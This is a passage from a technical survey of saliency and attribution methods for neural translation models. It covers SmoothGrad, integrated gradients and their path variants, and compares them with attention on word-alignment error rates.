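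Ding and colleagues hoped that SmoothGrad would also help with saturation, but it can do so only if the noise reaches beyond the flat region. In the one-variable example, a noisy copy of $x = 2$ has a non-zero gradient only if it falls below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.3 (15 per cent of the distance from 0 to 2), this happens about once in 2,300 samples, so an average over 50 samples would nearly always be exactly 0.

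#### Averaging signed gradients or their norms

The order of operations in the last step matters. The analyst can average the signed gradients and then reduce the result to a score, or compute the gradient's norm for each noisy copy and then average the norms. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) averages 2-norms.

Suppose the gradient at "Kollegen" is (0.2, 0) in all of four noisy copies, while the gradient at "Herr" is (0.5, 0) in two of them and (−0.5, 0) in the other two. Averaging the gradients first gives "Kollegen" a norm of 0.2 and "Herr" a norm of 0. Averaging the norms gives 0.2 and 0.5, so "Herr" now ranks first, although its influence has no consistent direction. In general,

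$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} \|g_s\| \;\geq\; \Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} g_s\Big\|$$

so fluctuations that would cancel in the average gradient still raise the average norm. Averaging norms makes the scores more stable from run to run, but it measures how strongly the model reacts near the input, including reactions that cancel out. Ding and colleagues average gradient × input scores, which keep their signs and can therefore cancel. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) also uses gradient × input to get one score per word from SmoothGrad and from integrated gradients.

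### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for absent information. They move from the baseline to the input in a straight line and collect the gradients on the way. For dimension $i$ of the input,

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the chosen output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line. In a text model, all the tokens move at once, and a token's score is the sum over the dimensions of its embedding.

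In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the increase in the output. In the example with two redundant sources of evidence, "Kollegen" and "ladies and" each get a score of 0.5.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

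$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $m = 5$ in the one-variable example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two of the five gradients are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With 51 points, the estimate is 0.98. With a single step and a zero baseline, the formula reduces to gradient × input, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out.

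Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for an English-German translation system, which they describe as highly non-linear. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen", most of the attribution for the output word "und" went to "and". They computed attributions only for the source tokens.

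#### Axioms and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the model, so they argued from properties that a method should have. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ only in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this in the one-variable example. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Gradients have this property, but the paper gives two equivalent networks for which layer-wise relevance propagation produces different scores.

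Another axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on. The linearity axiom requires the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. For instance, the integrated gradients for the logit of "gentlemen" minus the logit of "colleagues" are those for "gentlemen" minus those for "colleagues".

Completeness requires the scores to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The proof for integrated gradients is short. Let $h(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

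$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives $h(1) - h(0)$, which equals $F(x) - F(x')$. This still holds if $F$ has kinks, such as those of a ReLU, as long as $F$ is continuous and the path meets the kinks only at isolated points.

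The analyst can also use this result to check the numerical approximation. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, the approximation needs more steps. In the one-variable example, the estimate of 0.8 is 20 per cent too low.

The proof also works for curved paths, and each path gives a different set of scores with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. But averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$. The Shapley method from economics, which adds the features one at a time and averages over all orders, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these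 answers somewhat subjective. Researchers have since proved limits on what complete methods can reveal.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes using second derivatives, objects that integrated gradients can still be zero when the whole path is flat. In its ReLU example, the output is 0 all the way from the baseline to the input. Because the output doesn't change, completeness requires the attributions to sum to zero, so the example shows how much they depend on the choice of baseline.

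### Choosing a baseline for text

A black image is a natural baseline for a photograph, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. For translation, they set every source embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. They acknowledged that a zero vector is not a valid text input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the integrated gradients of a question-answering model, and suggested that the zero baseline might be the cause.

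Two special tokens are the usual alternatives. Padding tokens lengthen short sentences so that all sentences in a batch have equal length, and mask tokens hide words that a model such as BERT learns to fill in during training. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that the padding embedding is untrained and so might lie close to some words by chance, whereas the mask embedding is trained to stand in for any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suggest instead that training may have changed the padding embedding, but they also prefer the mask. They tested whether the output at the baseline is close to zero. With 25 tokens, it was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding. With one token, it was about 1.4 for both, so neither is neutral for very short inputs.

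Translation models and models such as GPT-2 usually have no mask token. Enguehard recommends padding instead, while Sinha Roy and Kundu accept either padding or zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a left-to-right language model never learned to treat either as missing information. It therefore uses a diffusion language model, which is trained to generate text by filling in masked positions. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses a masked prompt as its baseline, so its scores add up to the effect of replacing the masks with the prompt.

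The evidence on large left-to-right models conflicts. *GrAInS* found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the method performs poorly with a zero baseline because the large gradients near that baseline, where the embeddings look nothing like text, dominate the integral. In its example, early tokens got disproportionately high scores, which obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". However, the paper scored tokens with a norm instead of the usual signed sum, so contributions with opposite signs could not cancel.

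### A path that stays close to words

Even with a good baseline, nearly every point on the straight line from it to the input matches no token's embedding. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the halfway point between the mask embedding and a weighted average of the four most probable tokens' embeddings. These two vectors were almost at right angles, and at 99.4 per cent of positions the halfway vector was shorter than both. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) interpolated between words in six language models and found that, in about 20 per cent of cases, blending the outputs at the two ends could not explain the outputs in between.

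Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that passes near real words. For each word of the input, Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG) works as follows:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of the word in the embedding table.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. The "greedy" rule picks the neighbour that step 3 will change least, and the "max-count" rule picks the one with the most dimensions already between the word and the baseline.
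3. Keep those dimensions of the anchor, and replace each of the others with a value slightly closer to the baseline than the word's own. The result is a point on the path.
4. Start again from the anchor, and continue until there are $m$ points.
5. Multiply the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point in each dimension, and add up the products.

Suppose the word is at (1.0, 0.8), the baseline is at (0, 0), the anchor is at (0.7, 1.1) and $m = 10$. The anchor's first value lies between 0 and 1.0, so it stays. Its second value lies outside the range from 0 to 0.8, so it becomes 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.72. The new point is (0.7, 0.72), which is close to a real word but not exactly at one. Sanyal and Ren include this correction so that every dimension moves in only one direction, which they considered necessary for the sum to approximate the integral. Enguehard shows that this isn't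 necessary, because a more general form of the integral allows the path to reverse direction.

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on three models, each trained to classify film reviews from three datasets as positive or negative. They replaced the highest-scoring 20 per cent of words with padding and measured the change in the log-probability of the predicted class. A larger fall suggests that the method found words the model relied on. They also measured the change in probability after deleting those words or keeping only them. By their count, DIG did better than integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the SST2 dataset, the log-probability fell by 1.26 with DIG and by 0.95 with integrated gradients. People also ranked DIG's explanations higher on two sets of 50 sentences, which is evidence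 that the explanations are plausible.

The search for anchors contributed less than the method's design suggests. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, the fall for DistilBERT on the IMDB dataset was 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the best version of DIG and 0.45 for integrated gradients.

DIG is also harder to check for accuracy. Adding points lengthens its path, which increased the completeness error instead of reducing it. Sanyal and Ren therefore inserted midpoints between neighbouring points. Three rounds of insertion cut the error from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent, but the result on the log-probability test got slightly worse, as the fall shrank from 1.26 to 1.18.

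### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard raised a different objection to the straight path, which is that all the words move towards the baseline together, so the points in between can form a sentence with a different meaning or none. Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) changes one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. To score "Kollegen", it replaces that word's embedding with the mask embedding, moves it back to its original value in a straight line and integrates the gradient along the way. It repeats this for each word, then divides all the scores by their overall norm, which does not change their order.

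Enguehard repeated the film-review tests with both padding and mask baselines. The table shows the change in log-probability on SST2 after masking the top 20 per cent of words, so more negative numbers are better.

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | padding | −0.95 | −0.73 | −0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | mask | −1.96 | −1.44 | −0.98 |
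| DIG | padding | −1.22 | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| DIG | mask | −1.69 | −0.82 | −0.78 |
| SIG | padding | −1.99 | −1.35 | −1.30 |
| SIG | mask | −2.02 | −1.62 | −1.19 |

With the mask baseline, DIG's advantage over integrated gradients disappeared on all three datasets. For DistilBERT and RoBERTa, changing the baseline helped integrated gradients far more than discretizing the path did. With masks, SIG beat integrated gradients in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations, though often by a small margin. SIG's result for RoBERTa on IMDB went from −1.37 with masks to −0.86 with padding, although Enguehard calls the method robust to the choice of baseline.

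SIG satisfies completeness only word by word. Before the final rescaling, a word's score equals the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked, and the scores need not add up to any total for the sentence. Masking each word in turn and comparing the outputs therefore gives exactly the same word scores without gradients. For a sentence of 25 words, this takes 26 forward passes, whereas SIG with 50 steps takes 1,250 forward and backward passes to approximate the same scores. The gradients add only a breakdown of each score by embedding dimension. This equivalence also makes SIG's good results less surprising, since the tests themselves work by removing words.

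SIG also brings back the problem of redundant evidence. If "Kollegen" and "ladies and" are each enough for the model to predict "gentlemen", removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so both score 0. Integrated gradients gives each 0.5 because it removes them together.

### Newer paths

Sinha Roy and Kundu modified DIG to keep its path closer to the straight line. Their method, UDIG, places equally spaced points on that line, finds a real word near each point and then corrects the word as DIG does. On SST2 with DistilBERT, the log-probability fell by 1.65 with UDIG, 1.23 with DIG and 0.95 with integrated gradients. But UDIG used a mask baseline, while the figures for the older methods match those published for a padding baseline. Enguehard had already obtained a fall of 1.96 using ordinary integrated gradients with a mask baseline on the same model and dataset, so the new path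 may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

UDIG's median completeness error in this test was 25 per cent, far above the 5 per cent limit that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Sinha Roy and Kundu put DIG's error at 33 per cent, although Sanyal and Ren had reported 3.7 per cent for the same model, dataset and number of midpoint rounds.

DIG chooses anchors for each word separately, without checking that they make sense together, so a path near real words can still pass through impossible sentences. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) describes the same problem in genetic data, where moving each position to a valid value can still produce a combination that no one has observed.

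Other methods use the model to choose the path. Guided Integrated Gradients, reviewed in *FRInGe* (2026), first changes the features with small derivatives, which helps it avoid regions where gradients are extreme. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) use the model's gradients to define distances between inputs, then follow the shortest path. They prove that only such paths satisfy a stricter form of completeness, which rules out cancellation within a feature's score. These methods address unstable gradients, but they don't require the points on the path to correspond to words.

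### Cost

The table compares the number of backward passes for a 25-token source sentence and a 20-token translation when each output token gets its own scores. Each backward pass also needs a forward pass.

| Method | Settings | One output token | 20 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm or gradient × input | none | 1 | 20 |
| SmoothGrad | 30 samples | 30 | 600 |
| Integrated gradients | 50 steps | 50 | 1,000 |
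| Integrated gradients | 300 steps | 300 | 6,000 |
| DIG | 30 points, one round of midpoints | about 60 | about 1,200 |
| SIG | 10 steps per token | 250 | 5,000 |
| SIG | 50 steps per token | 1,250 | 25,000 |

DIG and UDIG also have to search the embedding table for neighbours. SIG is the only method here whose number of passes grows with the number of tokens to score, so including the target prefix requires even more passes.

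A graphics processor can run many of these passes in parallel, but scoring long texts is still slow. On a single Nvidia T4, Enguehard needed about an hour to score the SST2 sentences with SIG, and about five days to score 2,000 of the longer IMDB reviews with BERT. He recommends using fewer steps for long inputs. On SST2 with BERT, SIG with 10 steps still did better than integrated gradients with 250 (−1.14 against −1.00), using about the same amount of computation. Raising integrated gradients from 50 to 250 steps reduced its completeness error from 0.30 to 0.06 but barely changed its test result.

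## Scoring source words and recovering word alignments

Researchers have mostly checked saliency scores for translation against word alignments, which link each word of a translation to the source words it translates. Much of the evidence that SmoothGrad helps comes from these comparisons. But word alignments show which words correspond in meaning, and a model may have used other words to make its prediction.

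### Word alignment and its error rate

An annotator aligning "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen" with "ladies and gentlemen" would probably link "Kolleginnen" (female colleagues) to "ladies", "und" to "and", and "Kollegen" to "gentlemen". Earlier statistical translation systems needed these links, called alignments, to translate. Neural systems do not, but Ding and colleagues note that alignments still help with analyzing errors, inserting outside vocabulary and guiding human translators.

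Some links are debatable. "Liebe" (dear) has no counterpart of its own in the English phrase, though an annotator might accept a link to "ladies". Many test sets therefore distinguish sure links from possible ones, and the alignment error rate (AER) treats them differently:

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of predicted links, $S$ the set of sure links, and $P$ the set of all acceptable links, sure or possible. Suppose the annotator marked three sure links. A method finds two of them, "Kolleginnen" to "ladies" and "und" to "and", adds the possible link from "liebe" to "ladies", and wrongly links "und" to "gentlemen". Three of its four links are acceptable, and two of those are sure, so the AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.29, which papers usually report as 29. If the annotators mark no possible links, the AER is 1 minus the F1 score, as *Crowdsourcing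 Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) points out. F1 is high only if most predicted links are right and the method finds most of the right ones.

Researchers usually turn scores into links by linking each target word to its highest-scoring source word. This gives every target word exactly one source word, even if the target word corresponds to several or to none. Researchers can partly correct for this by training a second model in the opposite direction and merging the two sets of links. A common rule starts from the links found in both directions and adds neighbouring links found in only one.

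Alignment became the standard test largely because human annotations already existed. It also suited Ding and colleagues' question of which source word contributed most to a given target word, because the answer, like an alignment link, pairs a source word with a target word.

### Attention as an explanation

Before saliency, researchers usually read alignments from the cross-attention weights. The forward pass already computes a weight for every source token at every step, so this method needs no backward pass.

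Ding and colleagues objected that the model computes the attention weights before it chooses the output word. At step 1 of the debate example, the decoder computes them from only the start marker and the German sentence, then assigns probabilities to "Commissioner", "Mr" and every other word. If "Commissioner" should align with "Kommissar" and "Mr" with "Herr", the same weights cannot be right for both. Saliency avoids this problem because it is computed for one chosen word.

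One way to address this objection is to read the attention weights one step later, when the chosen word has become the decoder's input. Ferrando and Costa-jussà report that this lowers the AER, but argue that the later weights mainly show how closely the decoder's representation of a word matches its source counterpart, and are less informative about how the source led the model to choose that word.

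Attention weights also cover only part of the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, an input word can affect the output through the network's memory as well as through attention.

These objections are part of a wider dispute. He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) for the finding that attention correlates only weakly with the importance of input features. Ferrando and Costa-jussà credit that paper and Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) with showing that attention weights can change without affecting the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the original weights are not meaningless just because other weights give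 the same result, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova argued that saliency methods should be used to find which input words mattered, since they exist for that purpose.

Early critics of attention mostly studied models without a separate encoder and decoder, so their results may not carry over to translation models, where the decoder can access the source only through cross-attention. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that many of cross-attention's apparent alignment errors, such as heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token, reflect how the model balances the source against the target words generated so far. Attention can therefore be informative about a translation model even when it aligns words poorly.

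### Saliency and attention in three architectures

Ding and colleagues compared attention and saliency in three kinds of translation model: a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in fixed windows; an LSTM, a type of recurrent network; and a Transformer. They trained the models in both directions on 1.9 million German-English, 1.1 million English-French and 0.4 million Romanian-English sentence pairs. The test sets, in which people had aligned the words, had 508, 447 and 248 sentence pairs respectively.

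SmoothGrad used 30 samples and a noise level of 0.15 throughout. Free decoding has no human alignments, so the researchers ran an automatic aligner in both directions. They treated links found in both as sure and the rest as possible. The table gives the AER for translation into English, where lower is better.

| Model and method | German, force | French, force | Romanian, force | German, free | French, free | Romanian, free |
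|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Convolutional** | | | | | | |
| Attention | 38.5 | 27.4 | 40.9 | 27.4 | 23.6 | 32.5 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0 | 29.2 | 41.9 | 29.3 | 23.7 | 33.9 |
| Mean absolute gradient, SmoothGrad | 40.7 | 28.1 | 43.5 | 31.2 | 24.0 | 35.6 |
| Gradient × input | 33.1 | 22.7 | 37.1 | 18.2 | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| Gradient × input, SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 18.1 | 32.4 | 13.7 | 10.6 | 21.4 |
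| **LSTM** | | | | | | |
| Attention | 42.8 | 38.0 | 47.1 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 41.0 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 34.1 | 33.7 | 36.6 |
| Mean absolute gradient, SmoothGrad | 39.4 | 36.2 | 45.7 | 30.8 | 32.1 | 38.9 |
| Gradient × input | 47.5 | 41.6 | 54.2 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 44.1 |
| Gradient × input, SmoothGrad | 31.4 | 25.0 | 40.4 | 20.5 | 19.1 | 32.6 |
| **Transformer** | | | | | | |
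| Attention | 53.4 | 48.7 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 48.5 | 44.9 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 51.1 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 42.9 |
| Mean absolute gradient, SmoothGrad | 36.4 | 25.5 | 41.3 | 27.8 | 22.3 | 30.5 |
| Gradient × input | 77.7 | 72.5 | 74.6 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 71.9 |
| Gradient × input, SmoothGrad | 36.4 | 25.9 | 41.2 | 26.6 | 21.4 | 30.0 |

On the German-English Transformer under force decoding, plain gradient × input had an alignment error rate (AER) of 77.7, worse than attention at 53.4. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over noisy copies of the input, lowered it to 36.4. Plain gradient × input beat attention only on the convolutional model, so gradients are not generally better than attention. Averaging the attention weights over the same noisy inputs usually made them worse, which suggests that adding noise does not help by itself.

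The table gives weaker support for choosing the product over the mean absolute value. With SmoothGrad, the product did much better on the convolutional model and the LSTM, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its sign. On the Transformer, also with SmoothGrad, the two differed by at most 1.2 points, with a tie in one of the six columns and the mean absolute value slightly ahead in another.

The attention baseline for the Transformer, which averaged the final layer's attention heads (the parallel sets of weights within a layer), could also have been stronger. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the best alignments in layer 5 of their own six-layer German-English model.

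Scores can be concentrated on a few source words and still give the wrong alignment. Ding and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely the scores were spread over the source words. Entropy is low when a few words receive most of the weight. Under force decoding from German, the Transformer's attention had lower entropy than the convolutional model's (1.73 versus 2.09), but its alignment error rate was about 15 points higher.

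Error rates were generally lower under free decoding. In this setting, saliency was computed for words the model itself had generated, and its translations tended to be more literal than the human ones, which made them easier to align. The automatic reference may also have been more lenient, because links that the aligner found in only one direction still counted as acceptable. The drop from 36.4 to 26.6 for the smoothed Transformer therefore does not show that saliency is more faithful under free decoding.

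### Comparison with dedicated aligners

fast-align and GIZA++ are statistical tools that learn which words correspond from large collections of translated sentences. They normally process the test sentences along with the rest of the data. Ding and colleagues therefore also ran fast-align on sentences it had not seen during training, as a translator's software would have to do. The table shows the AER under force decoding after merging both directions.

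| Method | German-English | French-English | Romanian-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, smoothed gradient × input | 22.3 | 8.5 | 27.2 |
| LSTM, smoothed gradient × input | 23.7 | 13.8 | 32.0 |
| Transformer, smoothed gradient × input | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| Transformer, attention | 42.3 | 33.8 | 43.3 |
| fast-align | 27.0 | 10.5 | 32.1 |
| fast-align, unseen sentences | 30.0 | 13.6 | 35.9 |
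| GIZA++ | 21.4 | 5.9 | 27.9 |

The convolutional model beat fast-align on all three language pairs and GIZA++ on Romanian-English, without being trained to align words. Its largest lead over fast-align was 8.7 points on Romanian-English, against the version for unseen sentences. The lead over the ordinary version was 4.9 points. The smoothed Transformer was slightly worse than ordinary fast-align on every pair.

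Ding and colleagues had no separate development set with human alignments, so they used 30 of the 508 German-English test sentences to choose the noise level and sample count, and kept those sentences in the results. This overlap directly affects only the German-English figures for the Transformer. It is unlikely to explain a 41-point improvement, especially as the same settings brought similar improvements for French and Romanian.

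#### Aligners since 2019

Newer aligners have beaten all these results. In *OmniAlign*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several on 208 of the same 508 German-English pairs. GIZA++ scored 20.6 on this subset and 21.4 on the full set, so the two are probably about equally difficult. OmniAlign scored 11.0 and BinaryAlign, an earlier supervised tool, scored 7.8.

OmniAlign computes a vector for each token in its context and compares every source vector with every target vector. It keeps a pair if the two tokens match well enough in both directions. Its developers fine-tuned it on human alignments, including the other 300 German-English pairs. BinaryAlign's lead also depends on short inputs. On Chinese-English, its AER rose from 4.8 to 22.8 when Yang and colleagues joined five test samples, while OmniAlign's rose only from 8.5 to 8.6.

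Statistical aligners can still outperform methods based on language models when the model has seen little of the language. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* found that a statistical aligner did better on Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy, than a method based on a multilingual model whose training data did not explicitly include it.

*TransAlign* (2025) extracts word alignments from the encoder of NLLB, a translation model for 200 languages. The alignments were tested by using them to transfer word labels from one language to another, a common use that *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) also describes. On languages that both underlying models had seen in training, the average score was 80.0 with TransAlign and 78.7 with AccAlign, an aligner built on a multilingual sentence encoder. The encoder's vectors therefore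 contain useful alignment information, but these results do not show which source words led to a particular output word.

In decoder-only language models, researchers look for alignments in individual attention heads. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) identified heads that focus on source words and others that focus on cues such as the word "English" or a colon. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), a system for translating speech as it arrives, selects the eight heads for each language pair that best match another language model's alignments. Even so, on 78 diagnostic inputs, an average of 81 per cent of the attention went to parts of the prompt outside the source. Because the heads are selected for matching alignments, their good alignments are weak evidence about how the rest of the model works.

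Gradient alignment has also been used in speech recognition to find when each word begins and ends in a recording. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, tested sixteen models, including three language models that accept speech. Gradients gave a usable alignment for every model but were usually somewhat less accurate than a strong built-in aligner. They were clearly more accurate than self-attention on one of the three speech language models, with an average error of 99 milliseconds against 211 on conversational speech, but less accurate on the other two.

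Some of these findings differ from those for translation. For the small Whisper model, the average error was 75 milliseconds with the L2 norm of the gradient and 122 milliseconds with signed gradient × input. Neither SmoothGrad nor integrated gradients improved on a single gradient. One likely reason is that Zeyer and colleagues searched for the best alignment of the whole recording, keeping the words in order, so a noisy score at one moment had less effect. Translation reorders words, and Ding and colleagues chose the best source word for each target word separately.

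### Source words that matter to the whole translation

He et al. asked how much each source word matters to the translation as a whole. They used integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 300 steps to score every source word for every output word. They then added up each source word's scores over the translation and applied a softmax, so the scores for each sentence sum to 1.

Their example is "It has always taken place." and its French translation "Elle a toujours eu lieu." "Always" contributes 0.72 to "toujours" and small amounts to the other French words, for a total of 0.91. "It" has a total of only 0.23. The softmax converts these totals to importances of 0.22 and 0.12, which reduces a fourfold difference to less than twofold.

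#### Tests by changing the source

To test the scores, He and colleagues changed up to five of the highest-ranked words in each source sentence and measured the fall in BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a reference translation. They deleted the words, set their embeddings to zero, or replaced them with other words of the same part of speech. They trained Transformers on 1.9 to 35.5 million sentence pairs to translate between English and each of Chinese, French and Japanese, in both directions. They also trained an older recurrent model for Chinese-English.

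In all these settings, changing the words ranked highest by integrated gradients damaged translation more than changing those ranked highest by attention. For the Chinese-English Transformer, changing the top five words by integrated gradients left BLEU more than 4 points lower than changing five random words, and about 1 point lower than changing the top five by attention. Setting the embeddings of integrated gradients' top five words to zero cut BLEU by 55 per cent for the Transformer and 64 per cent for the recurrent model. Changing random nouns, verbs and adjectives, or words chosen by frequency, did only slightly more damage than changing random words.

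The zero-embedding test somewhat favours integrated gradients, because the method measures the effect of moving from zero embeddings to the real ones. Deletion and replacement led to the same ranking of methods, which is reassuring. He and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with an erasure method, which zeroes one word at a time and records the change in BLEU. Erasure did better when only one word was changed, but integrated gradients did better with two or more. These tests check a word's total importance and cannot show whether the method links it to the right output words.

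#### Finding untranslated words

A source word that the model fails to translate should contribute little to the output. Ten annotators found 553 such words in 178 of 500 Chinese-English translations. He et al. then flagged the words ranked least important by each method. With 10 per cent of words flagged, F1 was 0.32 for integrated gradients, 0.17 for erasure and 0.08 for attention. The best F1, 0.34 with 15 per cent flagged, is too low for finding errors automatically, but the scores could help a person decide where to look first.

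#### Which kinds of words matter

The kinds of words that mattered most varied with the language pair. In Chinese-English translation, nouns made up 38 per cent of the source words and received 41 per cent of the importance. In English-Japanese, prepositions and punctuation received more than their share. Punctuation made up 9.6 per cent of the words but received 12.0 per cent of the importance. He et al. suggest, but did not test, that punctuation marks off groups of words and so helps the model reorder them for Japanese. A word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure was almost unrelated to its importance.

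The number of target words aligned with a source word had a stronger effect. In Chinese-English, words with two or more counterparts made up 8.7 per cent of the source but received 14.6 per cent of the importance. Part of this may be due to the scoring method, since a word with two counterparts can receive a large contribution from each. Words with no counterpart made up 17.6 per cent of the source and still received 15.0 per cent of the importance. They may help the model interpret other words, although the softmax also keeps their share from falling very far.

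### When a faithful score disagrees with the alignment

Sundararajan and colleagues presented their English-German example as an alignment and judged that it made intuitive sense. For instance, "Morgen" was mostly attributed to "morning". They did not measure an error rate. We expect a faithful score to agree with a human alignment in simple cases like this one, but in several situations the two should differ.

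The French example from He and colleagues contains one of them. "Taken place" and "eu lieu" are both fixed expressions, and "eu" on its own means "had". An annotator working word by word might link "eu" to "taken". For "eu", the model's scores are 0.42 for "place" and 0.24 for "taken", so the highest-score rule links "eu" to "place". That choice is reasonable, because "place" tells the reader that "taken" does not have its usual meaning, but it would count as an error if the annotator had linked "eu" to "taken".

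Context can have the same effect in ordinary phrases. The German "Bank" can mean a bench or a financial institution. If the source also mentions a loan, the word for "loan" may do more to raise the probability of "bank" relative to "bench" than "Bank" itself does. An annotator would still link "bank" only to "Bank".

The target prefix causes a more serious problem. If the model predicts "gentlemen" mainly from "ladies and", all the German words may have low scores. The highest-score rule still aligns "gentlemen" with one of them, and a tiny difference can decide which. Ferrando and Costa-jussà criticize alignment tests for ignoring words predicted from the prefix. Their extreme case is hallucination, where a model produces fluent text that has little to do with the source. A faithful method should then show that the source hardly mattered, which an alignment cannot represent.

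Force decoding also causes disagreement, because the annotated word may not be the one to which the model gave the highest probability, as with "Commissioner" in the debate example.

A low AER doesn't prove that a method is faithful to the model either. GIZA++ matched the human alignments better than most of the saliency scores did, without any access to the translation models. A method could even reproduce every human link using only information about the two languages, which wouldn't explain how a particular model works.

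Ding and colleagues recognized that an alignment error can come from the translation model, the saliency method or ambiguity in the alignment itself, and that their experiments could not separate these causes. They therefore suggested testing saliency methods on simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject-verb agreement, instead of on word alignment. Yin and Neubig later did this with grammar tests.

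## Scoring the target words already produced

Some words in a translation have no counterpart in the source. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The airfields were crowded with airplanes as a result of many flight delays", where nothing in the Chinese source corresponds to "as a result of". In the paper's three test sets, annotators left between 4.7 and 9.2 per cent of the target words unaligned. The model may have predicted "result" mainly from "as a", which source-only scores cannot show.

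A saliency map that scores only source tokens can also hide how little the source adds once the target prefix is given. The system that Sundararajan and colleagues studied translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". When it predicts "Herren" (gentlemen), the prefix already contains "Damen und" (ladies and). With that prefix fixed, integrated gradients divide up only the rise in probability that comes from adding the source sentence. If "Damen und" alone makes "Herren" likely, that rise is small, and the source scores cannot show that the prefix is the reason.

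### Computing scores for the prefix

A prefix token can get its gradient from the same backward pass as a source token. For "gentlemen" in the debate sentence, the procedure is:

1. Fix both inputs: the German sentence and the prefix, which consists of the start marker and "Commissioner , ladies and".
2. Look up the embeddings and keep a separate copy for every position in both sequences.
3. Run the encoder and the decoder, and choose the output to explain, such as the probability of "gentlemen".
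4. Run the backward pass from that output. It reaches the German embeddings through cross-attention and the encoder, and the English ones through the decoder's self-attention and residual connections.
5. Reduce the gradient at each prefix embedding to one score, using a norm or gradient × input.

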